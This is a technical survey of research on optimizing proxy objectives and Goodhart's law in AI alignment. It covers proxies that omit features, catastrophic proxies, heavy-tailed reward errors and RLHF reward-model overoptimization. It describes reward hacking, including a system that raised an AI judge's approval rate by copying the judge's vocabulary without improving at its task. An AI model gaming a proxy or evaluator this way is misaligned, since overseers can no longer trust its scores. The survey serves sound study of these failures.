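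They prove that Compactness holds exactly when harm is guaranteed. For any proxy that omits a feature, optimization eventually takes true value below any given level, however low, if an unmentioned feature has a low enough lower bound. In Neth's example, x can never exceed about 4.32, where it would use up all the resources, so the gains from cutting y run out while the losses continue. If y could fall to −1, true value would end at about 3.3, a loss even from the start at (2, 2). If y could fall to −10, true value would end at about −5.7.

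Neth objects that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the original example with y bounded at zero, where a machine starting from (2, 2) does no harm. The theorem only establishes what would happen if the bound were lower. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every true objective that has a worst possible value. For example, replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) keeps the states in the same order but limits every value to between 0 and 1. The proxy still leads to the same inferior corner, yet Compactness fails. Neth adds that unbounded objectives cause other problems in decisions under uncertainty.

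Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every feasible state that maximizes true value has at least one feature that the proxy leaves out above its minimum. The proxy's optimum has all the omitted features at their minimum, so it cannot maximize true value. He compares the features to people bargaining over fixed resources, where a fair settlement would give something to at least one person the proxy leaves out.

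Minimal Balance implies only that maximizing the proxy is not ideal. Under Actual Balance, optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. This condition requires that some feature missing from the proxy is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The start at (3, 3) satisfies it because no feasible state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25. The start at (2, 2) does not satisfy it. Actual Balance depends only on how the true objective ranks states, so squeezing the values into a smaller range without changing their order doesn't affect whether it holds.

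Actual Balance already contains much of the conclusion. It assumes that losing a feature is worse than the status quo, and the earlier theorem shows that the machine will cause that loss, so the conclusion follows at once. The condition is useful mainly because designers can ask, without writing down the true objective, whether the proxy omits anything whose complete loss no gain elsewhere could offset. For Yudkowsky's machine that maximizes safety at the expense of freedom, most people would say that it does. The result also covers only the long run. Neth points out that the model doesn't determine how fast true value declines without further assumptions about the route, and that the decline may start immediately.

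### Stopping before the proxy fails

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss disappears if the machine keeps every unmentioned feature constant, because gains on a suitable proxy are then gains in true value. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that if a tree's height were unmentioned, the machine would have to keep cutting the tree back to stop it growing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider changing the proxy at regular intervals to cover the features whose trade-offs matter most at the time. This converges on the best feasible state if the unmentioned features stay fixed in each interval and some further assumptions hold. Neth replies that the designers would have to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and that if they could do that, they would not need a proxy.

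He also concludes that it would not be enough for a machine to obey the axioms of decision theory, such as having consistent preferences, because it could maximize a perfectly coherent objective and still kill everyone.

He is more sympathetic to what he calls chill optimization. The designers build the best proxy they can, let the machine maximize it, and stop it when things start to get worse. They then look for a better proxy and repeat. On the route in the table, this would stop the machine at a true value of about 6.58, only 0.06 below the best possible. If the machine cut y faster than it raised x from the beginning, they would stop it almost at once, with no gain and very little loss.

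The strategy requires much less knowledge than the others, but still a good deal. Someone must be able to tell whether true value is rising or falling, even though part of it is hard to measure and the effects may arrive late. A decline may have causes other than the proxy, such as a natural disaster, and improvements elsewhere may hide the harm a proxy does. The machine must also let people switch it off. Neth concludes that proxies may be acceptable if nobody optimizes them too hard, but that maximizing any fixed proxy tends to defeat its purpose in the long run. He applies this to cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism as well as to AI.

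### Why a uniformly small error is safe

An objective can be wrong everywhere and still be safe to maximize, if it is never wrong by much. Write V(x) for the true value of an option x and P(x) for its proxy score, and suppose that the two differ by at most ε on every option. Let x* be the option with the highest true value and x̂ the option with the highest proxy score. Then:

V(x̂) ≥ P(x̂) − ε

P(x̂) ≥ P(x*)

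P(x*) ≥ V(x*) − ε

The first and third lines hold because the error is never more than ε, and the second because x̂ has the highest proxy score. Together they give

V(x̂) ≥ V(x*) − 2ε

The machine's choice is therefore within 2ε of the best possible. This bound does not depend on how far x̂ is from human behaviour or how hard the machine searched. If ε is small, the chosen option is nearly optimal even if it is rare, large or unforeseen.

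In Neth's example, the proxy x and the true value x + y differ by y, which can be as large as 4.25. The bound then allows a loss of up to 8.5, which is more than the best state is worth, so it gives no protection.

Designers can hardly ever check every option. Suppose they have checked a set of familiar ones and found an error of at most ε on all of them, and let c be the best option in that set. If the machine goes on to choose some unfamiliar x̂, then V(c) ≤ P(c) + ε, and P(c) ≤ P(x̂), so

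V(c) − V(x̂) ≤ ε + [P(x̂) − V(x̂)]

The term in brackets is the amount by which the proxy overrates the chosen option. The choice can be worse than the best familiar option by more than 2ε only if that amount is more than ε. For a disaster, the proxy must overrate the option by nearly the size of the disaster. Harm beyond 2ε therefore requires the proxy's error to be larger on the machine's choice than on the cases the designers checked. An option that is far from the familiar ones is not harmful for that reason alone, but nobody has measured the proxy's error on it.

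Results about AI systems that learn from rewards have the same structure. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) shows that the loss from optimizing the wrong reward function is at most a constant times a measure of its distance from the right one. The constant includes a factor K, which is roughly the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy takes some step and how often that step appears in the distribution of situations used to measure the distance. If the policy is certain to take a step that has a probability of one in 10,000 in that distribution, K is at least 10,000, and the guarantee is correspondingly loose.

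*Correlated Proxies* has a bound that weakens with distance from a base policy, the ordinary behaviour that serves as the reference. It allows for a possible loss of

√((1 − r²) χ²) / r

where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. The loss is in units of the spread of the true reward. With r = 0.9, the allowance is about 0.48 when χ² is 1 and about 4.8 when χ² is 100. If the correlation is perfect, it is zero at any distance. This is close to the intermediate position on extremity, in which distance matters in proportion to what we don't know.

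By checking a sample of cases, designers can usually estimate the average error but not the worst error. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that if a learned reward function's expected error on test data is low enough, the loss from optimizing it is small even in the worst case. But if the error is low without being low enough, the resulting policy can still have a large loss. They argue that this happens mainly because optimizing the policy changes which situations it meets, so the data no longer represent them.

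An error can also be small at each step and large over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that attaches a small reward to an instrumental goal, one useful only as a means to the real goal. Suppose the real goal gives a reward of 100 but can be reached only once in a thousand steps, and the proxy wrongly adds 5 for every step the machine spends at the means. The machine does better on the proxy by staying at the means, where it gets 5 a step, than by pursuing the real goal, which averages 0.1 a step, so it never reaches the goal. The 2ε bound still holds, but it permits a loss of 10 a step when the most anyone could gain is 0.1. The error of 5 is small compared with the reward of 100, but it is 50 times the average return per step. The bound is reassuring only if ε is small compared with the value at stake over the machine's whole course of action.

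### How a single wrong score can lead to disaster

Cross and colleagues ask what can go wrong when designers limit how often errors occur but not how large they are. In their hypothetical, researchers train a machine until its objective passes some test of similarity to human values, then let it optimize the world.

As its power grows, an optimizer in this sense must concentrate probability on the highest-scoring states. Its average proxy score must also never fall as its power rises, and must approach the maximum as its power grows without limit. When scores have an upper and a lower limit, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring states exactly when the average approaches the maximum. Without those limits, an optimizer could raise its average score while leaving almost all the probability on low-scoring states, by putting a tiny amount on states with ever higher scores.

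The Boltzmann optimizer satisfies the definition, as does one that jumps to the top-scoring state as soon as it has any power. Cross and colleagues call a proxy η-catastrophic if every optimizer, from every starting distribution, eventually brings the average true value down to η or less. If they all bring it down to the lowest true value of any state, the proxy is called catastrophic. These criteria are demanding because they exclude proxies that have this effect under only some optimizers.

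In the simplest setting, the world has a finite number of states, |X|, and people and the machine's proxy each assign every state a score from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. The test limits the share of states on which the two scores differ. If people do not value all states equally and rate none of them perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass as soon as the limit allows disagreement on one state in |X|. This proxy copies every human score except that of the worst state, which it changes to 1, so every optimizer of the proxy ends up in that state. Any stricter limit would allow no disagreement, so only the true objective could pass.

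In one example, an agent at a railway junction controls two switches, one for each of two approaching trains. People prefer both trains to go straight. An unnecessary turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
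| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is exactly right on three of the four settings. If a Boltzmann optimizer starts with all four equally likely, it causes a crash about 70 per cent of the time at a power of 10, and more than 99 per cent of the time at a power of 50. Larger junctions need far stricter tests, because ten switches have 1,024 settings, and a proxy that is right on 99.9 per cent of them could still be wrong about one that causes a crash.

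The test is easier to satisfy safely when more states are perfect. If people give at least three different scores, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every state they rate perfect and at least one other. With 50 perfect states out of 1,000, it must be wrong about 51 states, or 5.1 per cent. At the junction, if people scored the first setting 1 instead of 0.9, a catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about two of the four settings.

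These theorems are consistent with the 2ε bound. The crash proxy has an error of 1 on one setting, so the bound is 2, which rules out nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. A test that only counts errors treats a disagreement of 0.01 over a short delay the same as a disagreement of 1 over a crash.

A natural fix is to allow small errors everywhere and make large ones rare. Cross and colleagues represent each state as a point in a bounded space of any number of dimensions, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms. Scores range from 0 to 1 and vary continuously across the space. A proxy passes the test if, for states drawn from a sampling distribution, the probability of an error larger than α is below β. They prove that, however small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes. To construct one, they add a spike to the human scores that reaches 1 at the worst state, then narrow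 it until sampled states almost never fall within it.

The spike has to be extremely steep, since it climbs almost the whole scale over a tiny distance. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* covers a case in which such a spike can't occur. If both reward functions have a limit on their steepness, and the sampling distribution gives every region at least some minimum density, the loss shrinks to zero as the measured distance between the functions does. When reward functions are smooth, a good result at one point is evidence about nearby points. Designers can't rely on this smoothness if small physical changes can make large differences to value, as in the railway example, where a single switch separates a delay from a crash.

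### An objective with every feature and the wrong weights

A proxy that includes every feature, an obvious answer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, can still be catastrophic. Cross and colleagues study such proxies that rise with each feature, as true value does, but trade features against one another at a different rate. Optimizing a proxy of this kind always leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no feature can rise unless another falls. For a bounded set of feasible states, they prove that an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a true value of η or less.

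They illustrate this with an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. The agent has accurate figures for the number of meals and for customer satisfaction, and its objective rises with both. Some objectives of this kind are still highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction altogether.

In Neth's example, the result depends heavily on how wrong the proxy's weights are. The proxy x + 0.5y, which gives beauty half its true weight, has its optimum at about (3.74, 2.74), where the true value is 6.47, against 6.64 at the best state. With a weight of 0.1 on y, the true value falls to about 5.05. Below 1/19, the machine sets y to zero, as it would if the proxy left y out. The worst states on this frontier are its two ends, so no proxy that includes both features can do worse than 4.25 in the limit, which is still an improvement on a start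 at (2, 2).

A proxy that includes all the features can be fully catastrophic only if the set of feasible states has an unusual shape. It must contain a state where no feature can be improved without worsening another, and none can be worsened without improving another. Cross and colleagues draw a rhombus in which two corners have this property, and describe such cases as possible but not very natural.

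### Whether training would produce such a proxy

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They call the spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned with people if the test is strong. Calculating the probability of catastrophe would require a distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which their model does not include.

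A machine that picks the highest-scoring setting can be more likely to pick a wrongly scored one when it has more settings to choose from, even if a smaller share of the scores are wrong. As a crude example, suppose training gets exactly one of the junction's four settings wrong, at random, and gives it a random score between 0 and 1. A crash becomes the top choice only if the error falls on the crash setting, a one-in-four chance, and the score exceeds 0.9, a one-in-ten chance. The overall probability is 2.5 per cent. Now suppose there are ten switches, which give 1,024 settings, with a best true score of 0.9 and ten random errors. Only about 1 per cent of the settings are now scored wrongly, down from 25 per cent, but the probability that at least one error scores above 0.9 is about 65 per cent. When that happens, the machine chooses a setting regardless of its true value.

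Training errors are unlikely to be random in this way. Cross and colleagues suggest a distribution that favours simple functions, since there is evidence that machine learning models generally lean towards them. An isolated spike at the worst state would then be improbable, unless some simple rule put it there. But a function that is short to describe on one computer can be long to describe on another, so changing the computer can make the function's probability arbitrarily high or low. Cross and colleagues conclude that a result of this kind would need a further assumption about which computer corresponds to a given training process.

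## When a very high score still means a good result

Nobody knows how likely training is to produce the worst proxies. An ordinary proxy also makes errors, though, and how those errors are distributed determines what a very high score is worth. Suppose someone draws an option at random from the reference distribution and writes its score as

S = V + X

where V is the option's true value and X is the error in the score. Both vary from one option to another. An optimizer picks options for which S is very high, and the question is how much of that height comes from V.

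### When value and error both follow a bell curve

Let V and X be independent, which means that knowing one gives no information about the other. Let both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero. Value has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of 4, so a typical error is twice as large as a typical difference in value. Among options with a score of s, the average value is then

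E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = s / 5

An option is worth one fifth of its score on average, so one that scores 10 is worth 2, and the other 8 points are error. The proxy is poor, but it remains useful at high scores because an option that scores 100 is still worth 20 on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this formula and show that it also holds approximately for any independent error confined to a narrow range.

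The score divides in this way because a bell curve makes a large value or a large error very improbable. The probability density of a value v and an error x is proportional to e^−(v²/2 + x²/8). For a total score of 10, the sum in parentheses is 50 if value supplies every point, 12.5 if error does, and 10 if value supplies 2 points and error supplies 8. The last split is about 12 times as likely as an error of 10 with no value.

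### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from the average, where the rare large values lie. The normal distribution has a light tail. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the draws that are at least 4 standard deviations above the average are also at least 5 above it, and this fraction shrinks with each further standard deviation.

In a heavy tail, the steps do not get harder in this way. Suppose an error is never below 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. About half of the errors above 4 also exceed 5, and the same fraction of those above 4,000 also exceed 5,000. Investment returns are a standard example of a heavy-tailed quantity. Formally, X is heavy-tailed if e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t, which means that P(X > x) eventually falls more slowly than any exponential.

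The table compares the two errors while value is still normally distributed with variance 1. It gives the average value of all options that score at or above the threshold. The average value of all options is 0.

| Score at least | Average value, normal error | Average value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 0.03 |

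The proxy with the heavy-tailed error works better at low thresholds but is almost useless at a score of 100. Anyone who compared the two proxies on ordinary options would choose it, because its error has a smaller variance (0.75 against 4) and it correlates better with true value (0.76 against 0.45).

The two cases differ because a high score is much stronger evidence of value when the error is normal than when it is heavy-tailed. With normal error, an option worth 2 needs an error of 8 to score 10, which is 90 times as likely as the error of 10 that a worthless option needs. This more than makes up for options worth 2 being about 7 times rarer. With heavy-tailed error, an option worth 2 needs an error of 98 to score 100, which is only about 8 per cent more likely than an error of 100. A score of 100 therefore barely raises the odds that an option is worth 2 rather than nothing, and nearly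 all the options that reach it are ordinary ones with enormous errors.

### What the theorems assume

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both patterns in general. It models optimization as keeping only the options that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold without limit. If value and error are independent, and the error's tail is heavy and more than a linear factor heavier than value's, the average value of the remaining options falls back to the average of all options. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the average value grows without limit.

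They call the first result catastrophic Goodhart, but it means only that the optimizer does no better than a random draw. Cross and colleagues reserve "catastrophic" for proxies that lead to the worst state of all. Independence rules out a result below the average, because an option with higher value needs less luck to pass the threshold. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post on Less Wrong, leaves the proof as an exercise.

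El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also model the score as the goal plus an error, but they ask whether the score still correlates with the goal among the top-scoring options. They call the effect weak if the correlation falls to zero and strong if it becomes negative. For most of their results, they too assume that goal and error are independent.

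With normal distributions, the correlation between goal and score among options that pass the threshold falls to zero extremely slowly as the threshold rises. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, which is on the border between light-tailed and heavy-tailed, the average goal value of those options rises to a plateau and stays there. If the error follows a power law, the average rises, then drops sharply towards its starting level. The correlation becomes negative because a low-value option needs a bigger error to pass the threshold, and in a power law the expected overshoot grows in proportion to the error needed. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

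If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and goal approaches 1 as selection becomes stricter, so a very high score is excellent evidence of a good result.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the case of a bounded goal. Under this rule, if a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, the smallest share of options it can safely select is the top 49 per cent. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict for other cases. In their simulation where both the goal and the error follow power laws, it would set the limit at about one option in 256, but harm begins only at about one in four million.

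### When the error depends on the value

Independence between a plan's value and the error in its score is a strong assumption. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to evaluate. But a plan that comes with a formal proof might be both better and easier to check.

Without the assumption, optimization can be worse than doing nothing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is lower. As selection tightens, more of the remaining options come from the low levels, where the tails are heaviest, and the average goal falls without limit. Measuring the average error and its variance at each level would not reveal the problem.

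Another simulation models a content recommender whose proxy for user satisfaction underestimates how strongly past recommendations change the user's preferences. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy correlated with true satisfaction at 0.8. The best candidate had a true satisfaction of 56,539, and the candidate with the highest proxy score had 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present this as compelling evidence about real systems, but the proxy's error came from a plausible mistake, not from a distribution chosen to make the proxy fail.

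Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence directly. If goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average goal above a high threshold s is approximately

s × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They conclude that dependence does not change the outcome in the light-tailed case. The correlation still falls to zero, but the goal keeps rising, which they call benign. This conclusion relies on their condition that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps a + c positive. In the example at the start of this section, the error varies more. With a = 1, b = 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point of score comes with a quarter of a point less value. Light tails therefore do not guarantee a good result when a proxy overrates bad options and underrates good ones this much.

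Their second case shows that a lighter tail is not always safer. The goal has an average of 1, and the largest errors occur where the goal is near zero. The average goal above a threshold s falls roughly as (1/s)^(b−1), where b is now the exponent of the error's power law and a larger b means a lighter tail. At s = 10, this gives 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. With a lighter tail, a large error is stronger evidence that the goal is near zero.

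### How a small divergence can hide a large gain

A common safeguard against faulty scores is to keep the policy close to a reference policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. They then train a language model to score highly on it, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. If the score is heavy-tailed, the language model can raise its score enormously while diverging only slightly from the original.

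Suppose the reference gives one output a probability of 0.000001, its score is 1,000,000, and all other outputs score about zero. The mean score is about 1. A new policy raises the probability of that output to 0.01 and lowers the others in proportion. Measured with natural logarithms, in units called nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 ≈ 0.08

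The mean score is now about 10,000. If an output were a hundred times rarer and its score a hundred times higher, raising its probability to only 0.0001 would give the same gain, with a divergence of about 0.0008.

Raising the probability of a rare output with score s from q to p increases the policy's divergence by about p × ln(p/q) and its mean score by about p × s. If the probability of a score of s falls like e^−s, then ln(1/q) equals s, and the divergence increases about as much as the mean score. If the probability falls like 1/s³, then ln(1/q) is only 3 × ln(s), which is about 41 for a score of a million.

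Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that, for any heavy-tailed reference, some policy has a mean score as high as one likes and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. If the score is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits the gain, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The same is true of value, so a policy that stays very close to the reference can gain almost no value if value is light-tailed. With a normal distribution, a divergence of 0.08 nats can raise the mean by at most 0.4 standard deviations. These results don't require value and error to be independent.

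These policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training would find them. They think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow, which could still let value rise. They also note that a bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents the problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the heavy tail but uses Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios and is closely related to chi-squared penalties. The paper proves that limiting Rényi divergence bounds how far the reward can inflate, for heavy tails that are still lighter than a power law. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6 nats, so a limit of 0.08 would rule out the new policy.

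### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the units of text a language model processes, and 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores of the written sequences looked approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

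Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found was very improbable under the language model. Producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats from that model and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03, the opposite of the example with the million-point output.

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) similarly reports that the upper tails of measured reward scores closely match a truncated normal distribution. But *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold. It adds that they did not run a parameter-stability analysis, which checks whether the fitted shape of the tail stays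 the same as that threshold moves. The measurements are also of the score, and a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed. Finally, 30,000 samples give no direct information about outputs that occur once in a billion, which a strong optimizer might reach.

### Measured curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of what happens to true value as optimization increases. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used the labels to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

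They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the gold score followed

Best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases, the gold score rises, reaches a peak and falls, while the proxy score continues to rise. For best-of-n, the formula puts the peak at d = α/(2β) and the return to the starting score at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the return comes at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. They fitted the best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, about 10 nats.

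Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same effect. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping early. It did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

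If errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, with no peak. The fall must therefore come from errors with another distribution, errors that depend on value, or a proxy that breaks down on unfamiliar answers. The experiment does not show which of these caused it.

The proxies varied in the amount of data behind them, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on divergence, the attainable gain grows roughly as

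√min(log M, K)

Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the expected reward of every other answer is average. The gain is therefore at most that of picking the best of those 2M answers, which grows as the square root of log M. A policy with a divergence of K nats also cannot gain more than √(2K) standard deviations. Since the smaller limit applies, optimizing beyond a divergence of roughly log M cannot help and may do harm. Collecting a thousand times as many comparisons would raise that threshold by only about 7 nats.

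They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the peak gold reward under best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak, against 80.3 per cent for the square root of M and 57.1 per cent for M itself. The evidence for the exact form is weaker, because log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, and with noisy labels log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The square root of log M fitted the larger proxies better.

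Designers can therefore use the 2026 work to plan for the peak, estimating roughly how hard to optimize from the amount of preference data they have. The theory does not explain why the gold reward falls beyond the peak, because it only sets an upper limit on the gain. It also assumes light-tailed rewards, and no one has yet tested the law with human preferences or in actual policy training.

### Whether there is only one peak

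If true reward has a single peak, designers who can measure it on a sample can search for the right amount of optimization. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that, for best-of-n and related methods, expected true reward either moves in one direction as optimization increases or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses samples with both proxy and true rewards to locate the turning point.

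The theorem covers every bounded, non-negative true reward, which seems too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 1 per cent, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n, the expected true reward is 0.41 at n = 1, rises to 0.63 at n = 3, falls to 0.29 at n = 25 and climbs back to 0.63 at n = 100. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found a rise, a fall and a second rise in a numerical simulation with a log-normal error, although they had doubts about the simulation's reliability. For best-of-n, it is safe to assume a single turning point if the true reward itself rises and then falls as the proxy score increases.

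*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) concludes that best-of-n sampling can keep improving even under heavy-tailed rewards, if the tail for correct answers dominates the tail for incorrect ones.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from the same literature. They argue that a trained system never exactly matches its developers' intent, that nobody can describe the mismatch well enough to rule out damage, and that the point where further optimization becomes harmful therefore cannot be found in advance. They recommend a principled limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI. Their claim that the harmful case is plausibly the default goes further than the theorems, which allow anything from steady improvement to unlimited loss, depending on the tails and on how error relates to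 value. Still, not knowing which case applies is a reason for caution. Measuring true reward along the way helps only if the measurement is trustworthy and the harm is reversible.

### Harm close to the reference

In these examples the harm comes from rare, high-scoring options, but harm can also occur close to the reference. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows this with a small model that has five possible outputs and two proxies. Its results are exact calculations and involve no language model.

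| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A's scores are too high for the two rarest outputs. Proxy B's scores are nearly right for every output except a, which is the most common and has no value. The optimizer works like the Boltzmann optimizer in the cauldron example. The expected true reward starts at 0.3085.

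| Optimization power k | True reward, proxy A | KL divergence (nats), proxy A | True reward, proxy B | KL divergence (nats), proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3085 | 0 | 0.3085 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.666 | 1.15 | 0.187 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.398 | 2.66 | 0.095 | 0.47 |

Under proxy A, true reward follows the familiar pattern, rising to about 0.666 and then falling to 0.398. The optimizer first moves probability from a to c, the best output, and then on to d and e. Under proxy B, true reward falls from the start. At k = 20, most of that fall has already happened, at less than half the divergence at which proxy A gives its best result. Even with unlimited power, an optimizer using proxy B would settle on output a, which the reference already produces half the time, so the divergence would be only 0.69 nats.

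The covariance between proxy score and true reward under the reference determines whether the curve initially rises or falls. It is about +0.10 for proxy A and −0.03 for proxy B. Designers who know the true reward of a sample of ordinary outputs could therefore detect B's fault before optimizing. The same check would not reveal A's fault, which lies in outputs that make up 4 per cent of the reference.

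Wahi also proves that staying close to the reference limits some of the damage when errors are bounded. If all the errors lie within a range of width w, a policy at a divergence of K nats can raise the average error by at most w × √(K/2). For proxy B at k = 20, this bound is 0.46, and the actual increase is 0.36. But the proxy already overrated the reference's outputs by 0.44 on average, and limiting distance does not remove that initial error.

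A policy that moves farther can even do less harm. In another example, three equally likely outputs have no value, but the proxy gives one of them a score of 1. A policy that shifts probability towards one of the other two lowers the average error, with a divergence of 0.28 nats. Raising the overrated output's probability from 0.33 to 0.40 increases the average error, even though the divergence is only 0.013 nats.

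Wahi cites a case from practice in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The rate rose because the system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

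## How edge instantiation differs from Goodhart effects

Some writers use the name Goodhart for edge instantiation as well, because it now covers so many ways for a proxy to fail. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark that people have since stretched the law until its meaning is unclear. They define a Goodhart effect more narrowly, as a case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Edge instantiation requires neither an existing relationship nor its collapse.

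### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who cannot measure their goal and so accepts only states of the world that score above some threshold on a proxy. They distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, which often occur together.

In the regressional kind, selecting for a high score also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, uses the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. The players will probably be better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant think this kind is unavoidable, because no inexact proxy can match its goal at the extremes. It is also the mildest kind, and *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to beat, because Bayes' theorem shows how far to discount a score. In the earlier bell-curve example, an option was worth a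 fifth of its score on average, so one that scores 4 is worth 0.8. An option that scores only 2 on a more accurate test, with an error variance of 0.25 instead of 4, is worth 1.6 on average, so it is the better choice.

In extremal Goodhart, selection moves the world into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For instance, wind speed rises with height near the ground, but this relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere.

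In the causal kind of Goodhart effect, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who raises pupils' grades by altering the records teaches them nothing. The grades may have been a good guide to learning until then, and a school that only selected pupils with high grades could have kept using them.

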